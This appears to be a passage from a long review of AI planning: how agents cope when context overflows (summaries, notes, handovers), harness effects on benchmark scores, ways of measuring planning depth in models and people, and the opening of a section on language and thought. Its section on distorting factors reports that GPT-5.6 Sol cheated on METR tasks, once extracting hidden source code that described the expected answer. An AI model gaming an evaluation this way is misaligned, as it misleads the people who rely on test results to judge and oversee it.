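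Current models still have trouble with long sequences. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) has models write code for three-dimensional scenes in which one event causes the next. GPT-6 Astra scored about a fifth as much on 13-stage sequences as on short ones. Its score fell much less when it worked in Codex CLI, an OpenAI harness (the software around a model that supplies its tools and manages its context). But the score of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 also fell to about a fifth in a similar harness, Claude Code, so a harness alone doesn't prevent the drop. Longer scenes may also be harder to plan, so this test doesn't isolate execution as the running-total task does.

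## What do notes and files add when a task outgrows the context window?

An agent that writes code or searches the web adds every command it runs, and every file or page it opens, to its context window. On a long task, this text can outgrow the window, and the agent must continue without some of it. A larger window postpones the problem, but the model may not use everything in it, and accuracy can fall long before the window is full.

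### Long text and competing text

In *CL-bench* (2026), models have to learn new material from the prompt and apply it. All of them did worse as the material got longer, at both high and low reasoning effort. But longer material also contains more to learn, so this doesn't show how much of the decline was caused by length itself.

Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, separated the effect of length from that of competing information by placing a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in texts of up to 32,000 tokens. The rest of the text was either neutral filler, such as random words, or similar sentences that gave codes for other things and sometimes a different code for the river. In texts of 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, the small open model Qwen2.5-1.5B found the right code at least 96% of the time in neutral filler, but only 11–21% of the time among competing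 sentences. In tests of five small models on shorter texts, sentences that gave the river a second code caused most of the harm.

The way attention works could explain this. Each token gets a weight, w, that depends on how well it matches what the model is looking for. Its share of the attention is

share = w / (w + the sum of all the other weights).

Suppose the right code has a weight of 1,000 and each of 1,000 filler tokens has a weight of 0.1. The code still gets 91% of the attention. If one rival also has a weight of 1,000, the code's share drops to 48%. In Liu's tests, the share of attention on the right sentence predicted errors much better than text length did. Liu didn't alter the attention to test whether a low share caused the errors. Gong's N-back experiments found that models often attended to the right item and still missed the match.

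The outdated values in Wang and Sun's tests were rivals of this kind, and planning in text produces them too.

*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) argues that length itself does harm, because accuracy fell even when the researchers hid the added tokens from the model's attention. Liu repeated the test and found that hiding the filler lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy by 46 percentage points at 32,000 tokens, while the same filler did not lower it when the model could see it. Hiding tokens leaves long gaps in the position numbers, which models don't encounter in training, so the method probably exaggerates the effect of length. But Liu also found that 4,096 tokens of blank space lowered the same model's score on a test of knowledge and reasoning from 59.1% to 36.0%, so length may still affect tasks other than finding a fact.

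Larger models seem to tolerate irrelevant text better. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5's accuracy on a set of visual puzzles went from 44.2% to 42.0% when researchers added unsolved puzzles to lengthen the context from about 99,000 to 790,000 tokens, a difference that was not statistically significant. However, *Reasoning Shift* (2026) found that extra context made models reason less. With a long enough prompt, Qwen3.5-27B wrote about half as much reasoning, and the models did worse mainly on medium and hard problems.

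Long tasks are often harder in ways that shortening the text can't fix. *ProgramDistill* (2026) tests models on repairs that depend on one another. Scores fell as the number of these repairs grew, even among runs with similar context lengths.

### What happens when the window fills up

The harness controls what stays in the context window. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a review of the source code of coding agents, describes several policies. SWE-agent keeps the first and most recent outputs and cuts those in between. Aider, OpenHands, Gemini CLI and Codex CLI have a model summarise the history when it reaches a set length, a process developers call compaction. Among the agents reviewed, only Gemini CLI then has the model check whether the summary left out anything critical.

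The model writes a summary before it is clear which details the task will need later, a basic weakness that *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) states formally. Each new summary also builds on the last one, so a detail that one summary drops can't reappear in the next unless the agent finds it again.

Choosing when to summarise may help. *AutoCompact* (2026) trains a coding agent to make this choice, for example by summarising after it has found the cause of a bug and before it starts the repair. At that point, the agent can leave out most of the files that turned out not to matter.

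### One bug fix across a reset

Suppose an agent has to fix a shop's sales report, which lists orders placed near midnight under the wrong date.

1. The agent finds that the report gets its times from a shared function, and changes that function to return local time. The report is now correct, but the invoice tests fail, because invoices use the same function and need universal time. The agent undoes the change.
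2. It starts converting the times inside the report's own code instead. It assumes that the database stores every order in universal time, but it has looked only at this year's orders.
3. The context window fills up. The harness clears it, and the agent resumes with the original request, the files and a note.

The files contain the half-finished conversion but no trace of the change the agent undid. The agent would learn from a good note that it should leave the shared function unchanged because invoices depend on it, check how the database stores older orders, finish the conversion, and run both sets of tests.

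If the note leaves out the failed attempt, the agent may decide the shared function is a tidier place for the conversion. It then changes the function, sees the invoice tests fail and undoes the change. This wastes time but does no lasting damage, as long as the tests exist and the agent runs them.

Recording the assumption as a fact is more dangerous. If the note lists all times as being in universal time, the agent has no reason to check. The tests may pass because they use recent orders, while the report gives wrong dates for older orders that the shop imported in local time.

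### Adding or removing only the summary

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of loss in *CompAct-Bench*, using 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts. They stopped a successful run a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through and had one of twelve models compress the history to about a tenth of its length. The same agent then continued from the summary, with only as many actions as the original run had needed to finish. It succeeded 56.7% of the time on average, and 68.5% with summaries by Claude Opus 5, the best of the twelve. Some runs might have failed even with the full history because the action limit was so tight.

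A second experiment gives a cleaner measure of what the summary adds, because the agent continued from the same point with and without one.

| Task and what the agent had | Stopped at 25% | Stopped at 50% | Stopped at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search, no summary | 26.9% | 15.4% | 7.4% |
| Web search, summary | 52.9% | 42.6% | 34.6% |
| Coding, original files, no summary | 48.5% | 35.5% | 15.6% |
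| Coding, edited files, no summary | 66.7% | 58.1% | 71.9% |
| Coding, edited files, summary | 64.0% | 72.7% | 86.1% |

The summary added 26 to 27 points on web search, where the agent's findings existed only in its context. On coding, it made little difference early on but added about 14 points later. The edited files helped more than the summary at the last stopping point, raising success from 15.6% to 71.9%. A half-finished program is therefore a kind of memory too, though it doesn't record why the agent made each change.

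Most failed runs used up all their actions. Chen and colleagues had a model label the errors in the summaries and checked a sample by hand. Among the failed runs, agents whose summary left out an important fact repeated finished work 18 percentage points more often. Summaries that presented a guess as fact were more common in runs that stopped early with a wrong answer (57%) than in those that used up their actions (46%). These are associations within failed runs, so they don't prove that a particular error caused a particular failure.

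A mistake like the one about the shop's database occurred in a search task. The agent had to identify a girls' school that merged with a boys' school in the 1990s to form a school with a Latin name. Just before the reset, it had found Emmanuel College, which fitted except that its name is Hebrew and its town didn't match. Two of the summaries that presented this as the answer led the agent to submit it after two actions. All twelve summaries also treated a "gold-rush town" as part of the question, although the agent had introduced it in its own searches. Only two summaries led to the right answer, and in one of those cases the agent found a web page that reproduced the question.

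*Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) traced 35 failed runs back to the action that caused the failure. In 29 of them, the agent was carrying out an entry in its summary. Of those entries, 22 had no support in what the agent had observed, and another three contradicted it. The paper proposes comparing each entry with the original outputs and deleting any entry they don't support.

A summary can also be more useful than the original history. In one of Chen and colleagues' tasks, the agent had searched for 145 rounds and overlooked two results that contained the answer. GPT-5.6 Sol identified both while writing its summary, and the agent finished in three actions instead of 49.

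### Handing over to a fresh context

Notes can also support a handover, where the agent that continues the task may be a different model with no history of its own. *Chained Recursive Language Models for Multi-Iteration Reasoning* (2026) gives each new context the original question and source material, a shared page of working notes and a short summary from the previous context. The system saves the full log elsewhere but normally leaves it out of the prompt.

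KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, tested how much such notes help. They interrupted a Qwen agent at 181 points in 75 coding tasks and had three models continue from the same files with different amounts of information. They measured effort as the median number of actions and tool outputs.

| What the successor received besides the files | Qwen: solved, effort | Gemma: solved, effort | Devstral: solved, effort |
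|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.4%, 99 | 42.5%, 49 | 34.3%, 175 |
| The full log | 52.5%, 41 | 49.2%, 21 | 49.2%, 73 |
| A summary in free prose | 51.4%, 53 | 44.2%, 33 | 43.6%, 123 |
| A note with fixed headings | 50.8%, 55 | 43.6%, 39 | 44.8%, 125 |

Notes clearly saved work, but their effect on the number of tasks solved was statistically significant only for Devstral. The full log did best, which suggests that the notes left out something useful, but it also made the first prompt about nine times as long as the notes did.

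The successor most needed information from the first agent when that agent had seen a test fail and had begun to respond, as in the bug fix above. In those cases, the Qwen successor needed a median of 122 actions and outputs when it had only the files. Information from the first agent raised Qwen's success rate by up to 12.9 percentage points and Devstral's by up to 19.4.

### Task lists and stored notes

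An agent can also write notes as it works, without waiting until its context is about to be reset. It can keep a task list in a file with the goal, the finished steps and the next ones, open it whenever it loses track, and replace outdated entries.

*Aligning Progress and Feasibility* (2026) tested an agent with a stored, stage-by-stage plan on ALFWorld's household tasks. Removing the plan lowered the success rate by 4.5 percentage points and lengthened the average run from 14.6 to 20.3 steps.

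Other comparisons found less benefit from notes. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) gave ten open models a tool for saving notes, which the harness then showed them at every step. On tasks that would take a person more than half an hour, the notes helped none of the models and made some worse. But the models could still see the conversation so far, so the notes often repeated what was in it. Saving a note also used one of at most 70 steps, and the harness ended any run that used more than 120,000 input tokens. The result is good evidence against adding notes to a task that still fits in the context window, but provides little evidence about tasks that outgrow it.

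*AgenticSTS* (2026) switched parts of an agent's memory on and off while it played a long game. The agent won six of ten games with a store of written skills and three of ten without it. With so few games, the difference could easily be due to chance.

When an agent has more notes than it can usefully read at once, the harness has to retrieve the relevant ones, usually by looking for notes that resemble the current situation. In *Selective Memory Retention for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Reddy (2026) found that GPT-5 mini solved 47 to 49 of 50 ALFWorld tasks with retrieved notes from earlier tasks, compared with 39 without any. Reddy then added misleading notes so that they made up three-quarters of the store. When the store had no size limit, the share of relevant notes among the top five fell from 20.2% to 12.4%, because the misleading notes closely resembled the current task. A system that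 discarded notes according to features such as age, past success and usefulness was hardly affected. Retrieval can therefore recreate the competition that Liu found inside the context window.

The harness must also control when the agent sees a note. In *Remember When It Matters* (2026), a second model maintains the notes and interrupts the agent only when a note seems relevant. Showing every note at every step sometimes worked about as well, but the benefits varied more across types of task.

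The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) cites a much larger effect. An agent that managed its own memory completed over 80% of tasks that spanned several linked sessions, while one that relied on a long context completed about 45%. This compares two whole agents, so factors other than the notes may have contributed. Notes can deteriorate, too. *Useful Memories Become Faulty* found that performance collapsed when a model kept rewriting its stored lessons into more general ones.

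### Chain of Computation

Most of these systems rely on a model to judge what will matter later. *Planning with Transformers* (Futuhi and Sturtevant, July 2026) proposes a design called Chain of Computation that avoids this judgement by dividing the context into blocks. Each block holds one instruction and everything needed to carry it out. At each step, the model reads one block and produces any actions to take, any new blocks, and a pointer, the number of the block to read next. A pointer of −1 ends the process.

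To move two disks from peg A to peg C in the Tower of Hanoi, for example, the model starts with a block containing that instruction. It writes three smaller instructions: move the small disk to B, move the large disk to C, and move the small disk from B to C. It then follows the pointers through them. With more disks, the model breaks some of these instructions into smaller ones, but it never has to read the whole history.

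Futuhi and Sturtevant trained small transformers from scratch on the individual steps of known procedures. They tested the networks on Blocksworld and on a puzzle in which the player sorts a stack of pancakes by flipping the top part. After training on 500 problems of each size from 5 to 40 pieces, the networks solved every new test problem in both. In a harder form of Blocksworld with several starting stacks, they solved 99.89%.

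Tests on the Tower of Hanoi revealed a weakness in the pointers. The system solved 92% of problems with 1 to 15 disks when 5% of the training steps were withheld, and 41% when half were withheld. Most failures came from arithmetic on block or disk numbers that the network hadn't been trained on, not from choosing the wrong kind of move. Futuhi and Sturtevant then replaced the pointers with a stack, from which the model always takes the top instruction. That version solved every problem with up to 20 disks when 15% of the distinct steps were withheld from training.

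They also used a stack for depth-first search, which follows one path through a maze until it reaches a dead end, then returns to an untried branch. The stack stores the untried branches so the model doesn't have to remember them. The system failed in one of 450 searches, in mazes of up to 31 × 31 cells. Unlike the Tower of Hanoi procedure, this task involves searching among alternatives, though the researchers chose the search method and used the stack to implement it.

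Qwen3.5-9B, about 778 times as large, completed none of the searches, either with the stack or with the whole history in its context. It usually went wrong at the first step, before any history had built up, so it probably failed because it lacked training on the task rather than because its context was long. A fairer test of the blocks would train the same small network with and without them.

Futuhi and Sturtevant also prove a theorem about the advantage of a short context. Let ε be the chance of an error when the model reads only what it needs, and c the greatest chance of recovering from an error. After many steps, the chance that the result is wrong is at least

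ε / (c + ε).

According to the theorem, as irrelevant text accumulates without limit, the error rate at each step rises until the model is only guessing among the tokens in its vocabulary. But in Liu's experiments, neutral text did almost no harm at 32,000 tokens, so clearing old text may help little at practical lengths unless it competes with the new text.

### GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

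ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple puzzle games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it with one harness and 99.9% with another. According to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* by ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, the lower score came from the Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. Astra used these notes well, recording positions, rules and unfinished plans in a compact code of its own, with entries such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west".

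The Provider Adapter harness adds two features designed by OpenAI, one that carries the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and one that compacts long conversations. The two well-known scores also come from different reasoning settings, so a comparison at the same setting is fairer.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
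| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The Provider Adapter scored far higher at every setting, and its runs cost less. It used 49% fewer tokens on the combinations of game and setting that were solved with both harnesses. These differences are too large and consistent to dismiss as chance, and better access to earlier work is the most likely explanation. But ARC Prize reports no scores for either feature alone. The gap was still 61.5 percentage points with reasoning effort set to "none", when there should have been little hidden reasoning to keep. Compaction may therefore account for much of the gain, unless that setting leaves some hidden reasoning on.

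OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes an earlier test of the same two features on GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and cut the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and using compaction raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI benefits from a higher score, and it too reports only the combined effect of the two features.

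OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning visible, so the Standard harness also puts them in an unfamiliar situation. Pai and Xian found that gpt-oss-120b failed when they moved its reasoning into ordinary messages, which suggests that this unfamiliarity can matter a great deal. Part of Astra's gain may therefore come from working in conditions that match its training rather than from having more information.

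The harness also affects comparisons between models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only the lower figure came from the Standard harness. Astra's best score on that harness was 62.7%, which is still a large improvement.

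## What do the measures of planning capacity measure?

GPT-5.4 did better than chance at planning seven steps ahead on star graphs, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360 competition problems, and GPT-5 added 2,176 numbers in one turn. These results can't be compared on one scale because each test measures something different.

### Three problems and four quantities

Plan length is the number of actions in a solution. The number of alternatives is how many actions the planner can choose from at one point. Search depth is how many actions ahead the planner has to look before it can tell a good choice from a bad one. Human working time is how long a person needs. Three small problems show how far these can come apart:

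| Problem | Plan length | Alternatives | Search depth | Human working time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi with five disks, for someone who knows the rule | 31 moves | 2 or 3 legal moves each time | 0, because the rule gives the move | 1 minute |
| Star graph with ten branches of five places | 5 moves | 10 at the centre, then 1 | 5 steps | 20 seconds |
| Choosing one of two settings on a machine with a 60-page manual | 1 action | 2 | 1 step | 2 hours |

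The times are rough estimates that assume two seconds per disk move, five seconds to find a road in the list (four lookups, working back from the goal) and two minutes per page.

The Tower of Hanoi has the longest plan, the star graph has the most alternatives and the deepest search, and the manual takes by far the most time. The number of alternatives and the depth of the search can also vary separately. If each branch of the star graph had only one place, there would still be ten alternatives, but the goal would be next to the centre. If every place on the five-step map offered ten new roads, there would be 100,000 (10⁵) routes to consider instead of ten.

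Search depth also depends on the planner's method. Someone who doesn't know the rule for solving the Tower of Hanoi may have to search for moves that the rule would give directly.

### Eight kinds of planning question

A single score for planning may also combine several abilities. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, looked for these abilities using ACPBench-Hard, a set of 1,040 questions from 13 planning domains. The model has to write each answer itself, and a program checks it. The predecessor, *ACPBench* (2024), used yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions.

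There are eight kinds of question, with 130 of each. The examples below use the earlier Blocksworld problem, in which block 1 is on block 4, block 4 is on block 2, and block 3 stands alone. The goal is to have block 2 on block 1 and block 4 on block 3.

| Subtask | What the model has to find | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Applicability | Every action that is possible now | Unstack 1 from 4; pick up 3 |
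| Progression | What an action changes | Unstacking 1 from 4 fills the hand and uncovers 4 |
| Validation | The first invalid step in a plan | Step 1, if the plan starts by picking up 2 |
| Justification | Steps that a plan can do without | Picking 1 up from the table and putting it back |
| Next action | An action that leads towards the goal | Unstack 1 from 4 |
| Landmark | A fact that must be true at some point in every valid plan | The hand holds 2 |
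| Reachability | A fact that can never become true | Block 1 is on itself |
| Action reachability | An action that can never become possible | Stack 1 on itself |

Huang and colleagues tested open models from three families: Qwen (0.8 to 27 billion parameters), Google's Gemma 4 and IBM's Granite 3.3. The models answered directly, with a chain of thought, or with scratch files. With scratch files, each model worked in the OpenCode harness and kept four files, which listed the states still to explore, the states it had checked, the dead ends and the candidate answers.

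### Two abilities that can't replace each other

To analyse the answers, Huang and colleagues used item response theory, which educational testers developed to estimate ability and difficulty from right and wrong answers. Each combination of model and condition counts as one test-taker. In the simplest version, a test-taker with ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly with probability

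p = σ(θ − b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

When ability equals difficulty, the probability is 50%. It rises to 73% when ability is one unit higher and to 88% when it is two units higher.

If planning needs two abilities, there are two obvious ways to combine them. In a compensatory model, strength in one makes up for weakness in the other:

p = σ(θ₁ + θ₂ − d),

where d is the question's overall difficulty. In a noncompensatory model, the test-taker has to succeed on both counts:

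p = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂).

Suppose a test-taker has abilities of 3 and −3, and all the difficulties are zero. The compensatory formula gives a 50% chance of a correct answer. The noncompensatory formula gives 0.95 × 0.05, or about 5%.

Huang and colleagues compared these versions by how well they predicted answers left out of the fit, and by AIC and BIC, two standard criteria that penalise extra parameters. Lower values are better in every column.

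| Version | Prediction error on held-out answers | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ability | 0.357 | 21,245 | 21,460 |
| Two, compensatory | 0.353 | 23,033 | 23,462 |
| Two, noncompensatory | 0.325 | 20,978 | 21,408 |
| Three, noncompensatory | 0.321 | 22,824 | 23,468 |

Adding a second ability helps noticeably only if the first can't make up for it, and adding a third helps little. Huang and colleagues therefore chose two noncompensatory abilities.

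The BIC column supports the choice of two abilities less than it seems to. BIC's penalty grows with the sample size, and the published figures match a sample of nine, the number of models in that analysis. With a sample of 27, the number of test-takers, BIC would favour a single ability, with a score of about 22,656 against 23,801 for two (lower is better). Two abilities still do better on AIC and in predicting held-out answers, although the share predicted correctly rises only from 84.7% to 86.1%. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark's division into subtasks may also have contributed to the pattern.

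### Which ability does written reasoning improve?

Applicability, progression and validation depend mostly on what Huang and colleagues call operational reasoning, the ability to work out which actions are possible and what they change. Landmarks and both kinds of reachability depend mostly on structural enumeration, which requires a view of all the states that actions could lead to.

Compared with direct answers, a chain of thought raised operational reasoning by 1.81 units and lowered structural enumeration by 0.39. Scratch files raised the former by 1.97 and lowered the latter by 1.19. Larger models were much better at operational reasoning but hardly better at structural enumeration.

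For seven of the eight models with a working harness, overall accuracy was no higher with scratch files than with a chain of thought. On 800 questions, Qwen3.5-27B scored 47.8% with direct answers, 62.0% with a chain of thought and 53.6% with scratch files. On the quarter of questions that required the second ability most, it scored 5.5% with a chain of thought and 1.0% with scratch files. Differences are hard to detect when scores are this close to zero, so the second ability may vary more than these scores show.

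In one failure on a delivery problem, the model had to name an action that could never become possible, but it chose a flight that was possible immediately. It had assumed that only the plane's starting location was an airport, although the problem listed others. Its notes included a reminder to check for other airports, but it answered without checking.

Huang and colleagues then gave Qwen3.5-27B a complete list of the reachable facts. Its accuracy on reachability rose from 56.9% with an ordinary chain of thought to 70.0%. When the model had to write a program to produce such a list, accuracy fell to 35.4%, mostly because the program described the problem wrongly. They conclude that the model can use an enumeration but can't produce one. This conclusion fits the reachability results, but supplying the information did not help with landmarks, where accuracy went from 53.8% to 52.3%, and barely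 helped with action reachability, where it went from 6.9% to 10.0%.

Some written help did improve the second ability. When the model repeatedly analysed its failures, its accuracy on landmarks rose to 65.4%. So the results are stronger evidence against these particular scratch files than against writing in general. The largest models tested had 27 billion parameters, and larger commercial models may behave differently.

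The data also confirm that plan length is a poor guide to difficulty. Questions with longer plans were slightly harder on the first ability (a correlation of 0.11) and easier on the second (−0.28). A rough measure of the number of alternatives correlated weakly with difficulty on the second ability (0.16) and hardly at all on the first.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human expert. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the task length, in human expert time, at which the agent is expected to succeed half the time. The horizon does not measure how long the agent works, and agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

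METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each agent six times per task and fits a curve to the results, which we can write as

p = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t)),

where t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. This is the item response formula with human time in place of an estimated difficulty. If h is two hours and β is 1, the agent should complete 27% of four-hour tasks, and its 80% horizon is 46 minutes.

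*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, put OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. In May 2026, METR added an estimate of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but it warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks. When an agent completes nearly all the longest tasks, it is hard to estimate the task length at which its success rate would fall to half.

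A time horizon measures how well a whole agent, including its tools and harness, performs on a particular set of tasks. The agent may plan well and still fail because it lacks knowledge, misuses a tool or can't recover from an error. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. A two-hour task may also need very little search, as with the machine's manual.

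Tasks that take people the same amount of time can differ greatly in difficulty for an agent. One METR estimate put GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always completed about a third, never completed another third and sometimes completed the rest. METR excludes work that divides easily into independent parts, so a thousand one-hour maths problems still count as one-hour tasks. But this rule doesn't ensure that a long task needs a deep plan.

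The tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and computer use. METR found similar growth there but different absolute horizons, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), used much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models were weaker on tasks where success depends on judgement. METR's staff considered none of the model-designed evaluations useful, though newer models came closer to an acceptable standard. In *The Most Important Charts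 in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Ramez Naam uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmark horizons greatly overstate the length of real research tasks that models can complete.

### Estimating how far ahead people plan

Psychologists can't observe search depth directly either, and some of their standard tasks limit it. *Distinct developmental trajectories in the cognitive components of complex planning* points out that the widely used two-step task requires looking only two steps ahead, so it can't show whether someone could plan further.

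Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, used a harder game, in which two players take turns placing pieces on a 4 × 9 board and try to get four in a row. They then fitted a search program to each person's moves:

1. The program scores a position by counting patterns of pieces and giving each a weight.
2. It extends the most promising line of play, considers the opponent's replies and drops weak moves.
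3. It repeats this until it stops at random, then chooses a move. Random noise and occasional missed patterns make it err as people do.
4. The researchers adjust the weights, the amount of search and the error rates until the program's choices match the person's as closely as possible.

Planning depth is the length of the program's best line of play when its search ends. The program predicted 40.8% of the moves not used to fit it, far more than chance. It also partly predicted how long people thought and where they looked.

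Most estimates were between 4 and 6 moves. When 30 people played over five sessions, their estimated depth rose by about a quarter of a move per session, although they also played faster. When players had 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move, their estimated depth rose with the time available, but they did not play better. By the program's estimates, players with more time also overlooked more patterns, which would explain why their play did not improve.

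The change in estimated planning depth with practice is more trustworthy than the estimate itself. Van Opheusden and colleagues note that people report planning fewer moves ahead than the estimate, and that earlier studies also found lower numbers. The program often keeps searching after its choice has settled, whereas people tend to stop, and a version that stops earlier gives lower estimates. The later moves in a line are also much vaguer than the first few.

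Depth is a poor measure of how many positions a player considers. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* reuses the fitted program as a model of an expert, which searches about five moves deep but extends its tree in 636 rounds. Greater depth also doesn't rule out better pattern recognition, the rival explanation of expertise that Gobet and Waters (2023) discuss in *Searching for answers*. Van Opheusden and colleagues found that experts remembered the relevant patterns better, and suggest that this lets them evaluate more positions in the same time and so search deeper.

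GPT-5.4's seven steps therefore do not show that it plans further ahead than people. Its figure is the greatest depth at which it beat guessing on maps with one choice. The human figure comes from a program fitted to a game in which nearly every move offers many choices.

### What can distort the results

A model may have seen a problem or its solution in training. Newly generated star graphs and disguised names reduce this risk. METR keeps some tasks private and, when it tests open models, looks for providers that won't retain them. A private or newly generated problem can still resemble published ones closely enough for a model to reuse a known method.

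Shortcuts let a planner pass a test without doing the planning it is meant to require. In the grid puzzles of *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, people had to collect every gem without visiting any point twice. Always going to the nearest gem solved some puzzles, but another required planning five gems ahead. A correct solution is therefore evidence of planning depth only on puzzles where the nearest-gem rule fails.

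Agents can also find shortcuts in the test. METR (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model it had tested with its standard harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated runs in which it cheated.

Guessing matters most when a test supplies the possible answers. Using a chain of thought, the models in Huang's study averaged 63.0% on yes-or-no questions about action reachability and 69.0% on questions with four options, but 2.8% when they had to write an answer. The skill formula from the star-graph tests, which corrects for guessing, turns the first two scores into 0.26 and 0.59, so guessing explains only part of the gap. The options also let the model check possible answers instead of having to find one itself.

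A test of planning without written reasoning may not work if the model can reason in its answer. Xu and colleagues avoided this by asking only for the first node on a star graph. In the study by Huang and colleagues, the answers to applicability and progression questions are lists, so even a direct answer gives the model some written state to use as it continues. Their prompt for direct answers also included instructions for formatting a reasoning trace. They switched off the models' thinking mode, but that alone wouldn't prevent reasoning in the answer.

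Too few output tokens can make a capable model look weak. Huang and colleagues allowed the Qwen3.5 models 32,768 tokens for a chain of thought in the first turn, Gemma 16,384 and Granite 8,192, so the families are hard to compare. The scratch-file condition allowed 32,768 per turn, so a smaller token limit doesn't explain its worse results, though its limit of 20 minutes per question might. When Gemma-4-12B had to write programs to enumerate states, 51% of its attempts used all 32,768 tokens. METR checks whether each agent had enough tokens before publishing a horizon.

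A model can also give a wrong answer when its activations contain information about the right one. When Huang's team asked models whether candidate answers were valid, the models were right 50% of the time on average, while probes on their activations were right 66% of the time. Like any probe result, this doesn't show that the models could have used the information.

### The measures compared

| Measure | What it isolates | What it cannot show |
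|---|---|---|
| Plan length | The number of actions in a solution | Whether finding them required any search |
| Latent planning capacity | The depth at which a model beats guessing without writing | Reliable planning at that depth, or planning on other kinds of problem |
| Probes and causal interventions | Whether activations contain particular information, and whether changing it changes the output | That a model has no plan, if the method finds none |
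| Opaque serial depth | The longest chain of operations that a design allows between readable points | Whether the model uses that depth to plan |
| Execution horizon | How many steps of a known procedure a model can carry out | Whether the model could have found the procedure |
| Abilities from item response theory | Differences between kinds of question that an average score hides | Which internal mechanisms cause the differences |
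| METR's time horizon | The difficulty, in human working time, of tasks an agent can complete | How far ahead the agent plans, or how much its harness contributes |
| Search depth fitted to human moves | How a person's apparent look-ahead changes with practice or time pressure | An exact depth that doesn't depend on the search program |

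## How do philosophers think language supports thought, and does human evidence agree?

People often talk to themselves when they plan. Someone preparing for a journey may run through the steps silently, or write them down and cross them off. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about how much the words contribute to thinking. They might only record thoughts the person could have had without them, or they might be part of how the person thinks.

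Nearly everyone accepts that people need language to learn many of the things they think about. Physicists worked together for years to arrive at the concept of an electron, for example, and a person without language could hardly acquire it. But someone who learned about electrons from a book might later think about them without using words, so the dispute is mainly about what words do while a person is thinking.

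### Fodor's inner code

The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that people think in an inner code, which he called Mentalese or the language of thought. *Material Symbols* (Clark, 2006) quotes his description of knowing a language as "knowing how to pair its expressions with Mentalese expressions". On this view, when someone hears that the bank closes at four, the brain translates the sentence into Mentalese and reasons with the translation rather than the English words.

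Wheeler (2004), in *Is Language the Ultimate Artefact?*, summarises an argument that Fodor gave for this view in 1975. Its steps are roughly these:

1. To learn what a word means, a child has to form hypotheses about its meaning and test them.
2. The child needs a language-like system in which to express those hypotheses.
3. That system can't be the language the child is still learning.
4. It can't be some other learned language either, because the child would have needed yet another system to learn that one.
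5. So the child must be born with a language-like inner code.

The argument depends mostly on its first step. It fails if a child can learn "dog" by gradually associating the sound with dogs, without forming any hypothesis.

Fodor's view still allows language to help with planning. Reading "eggs" on a shopping list brings back the Mentalese thought about eggs, but the word only triggers the thought and isn't part of it. The philosopher Paul Churchland rejects Mentalese and thinks the brain translates words into patterns of activity much richer than the words. Clark counts this as a translation view too, since the words again play no further part once the brain has understood them.

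Fodor allowed for exceptions. In 1998 he wrote that some arithmetic might consist of memorised procedures for handling number symbols, such as carrying the 2. He thought this made no difference to the philosophical questions that interested him.

### Vygotsky on speech turned inward

Young children often talk aloud to themselves while they play or work on a problem. The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky thought they were guiding themselves the way adults had guided them in conversation. As children grow older, this speech becomes silent.

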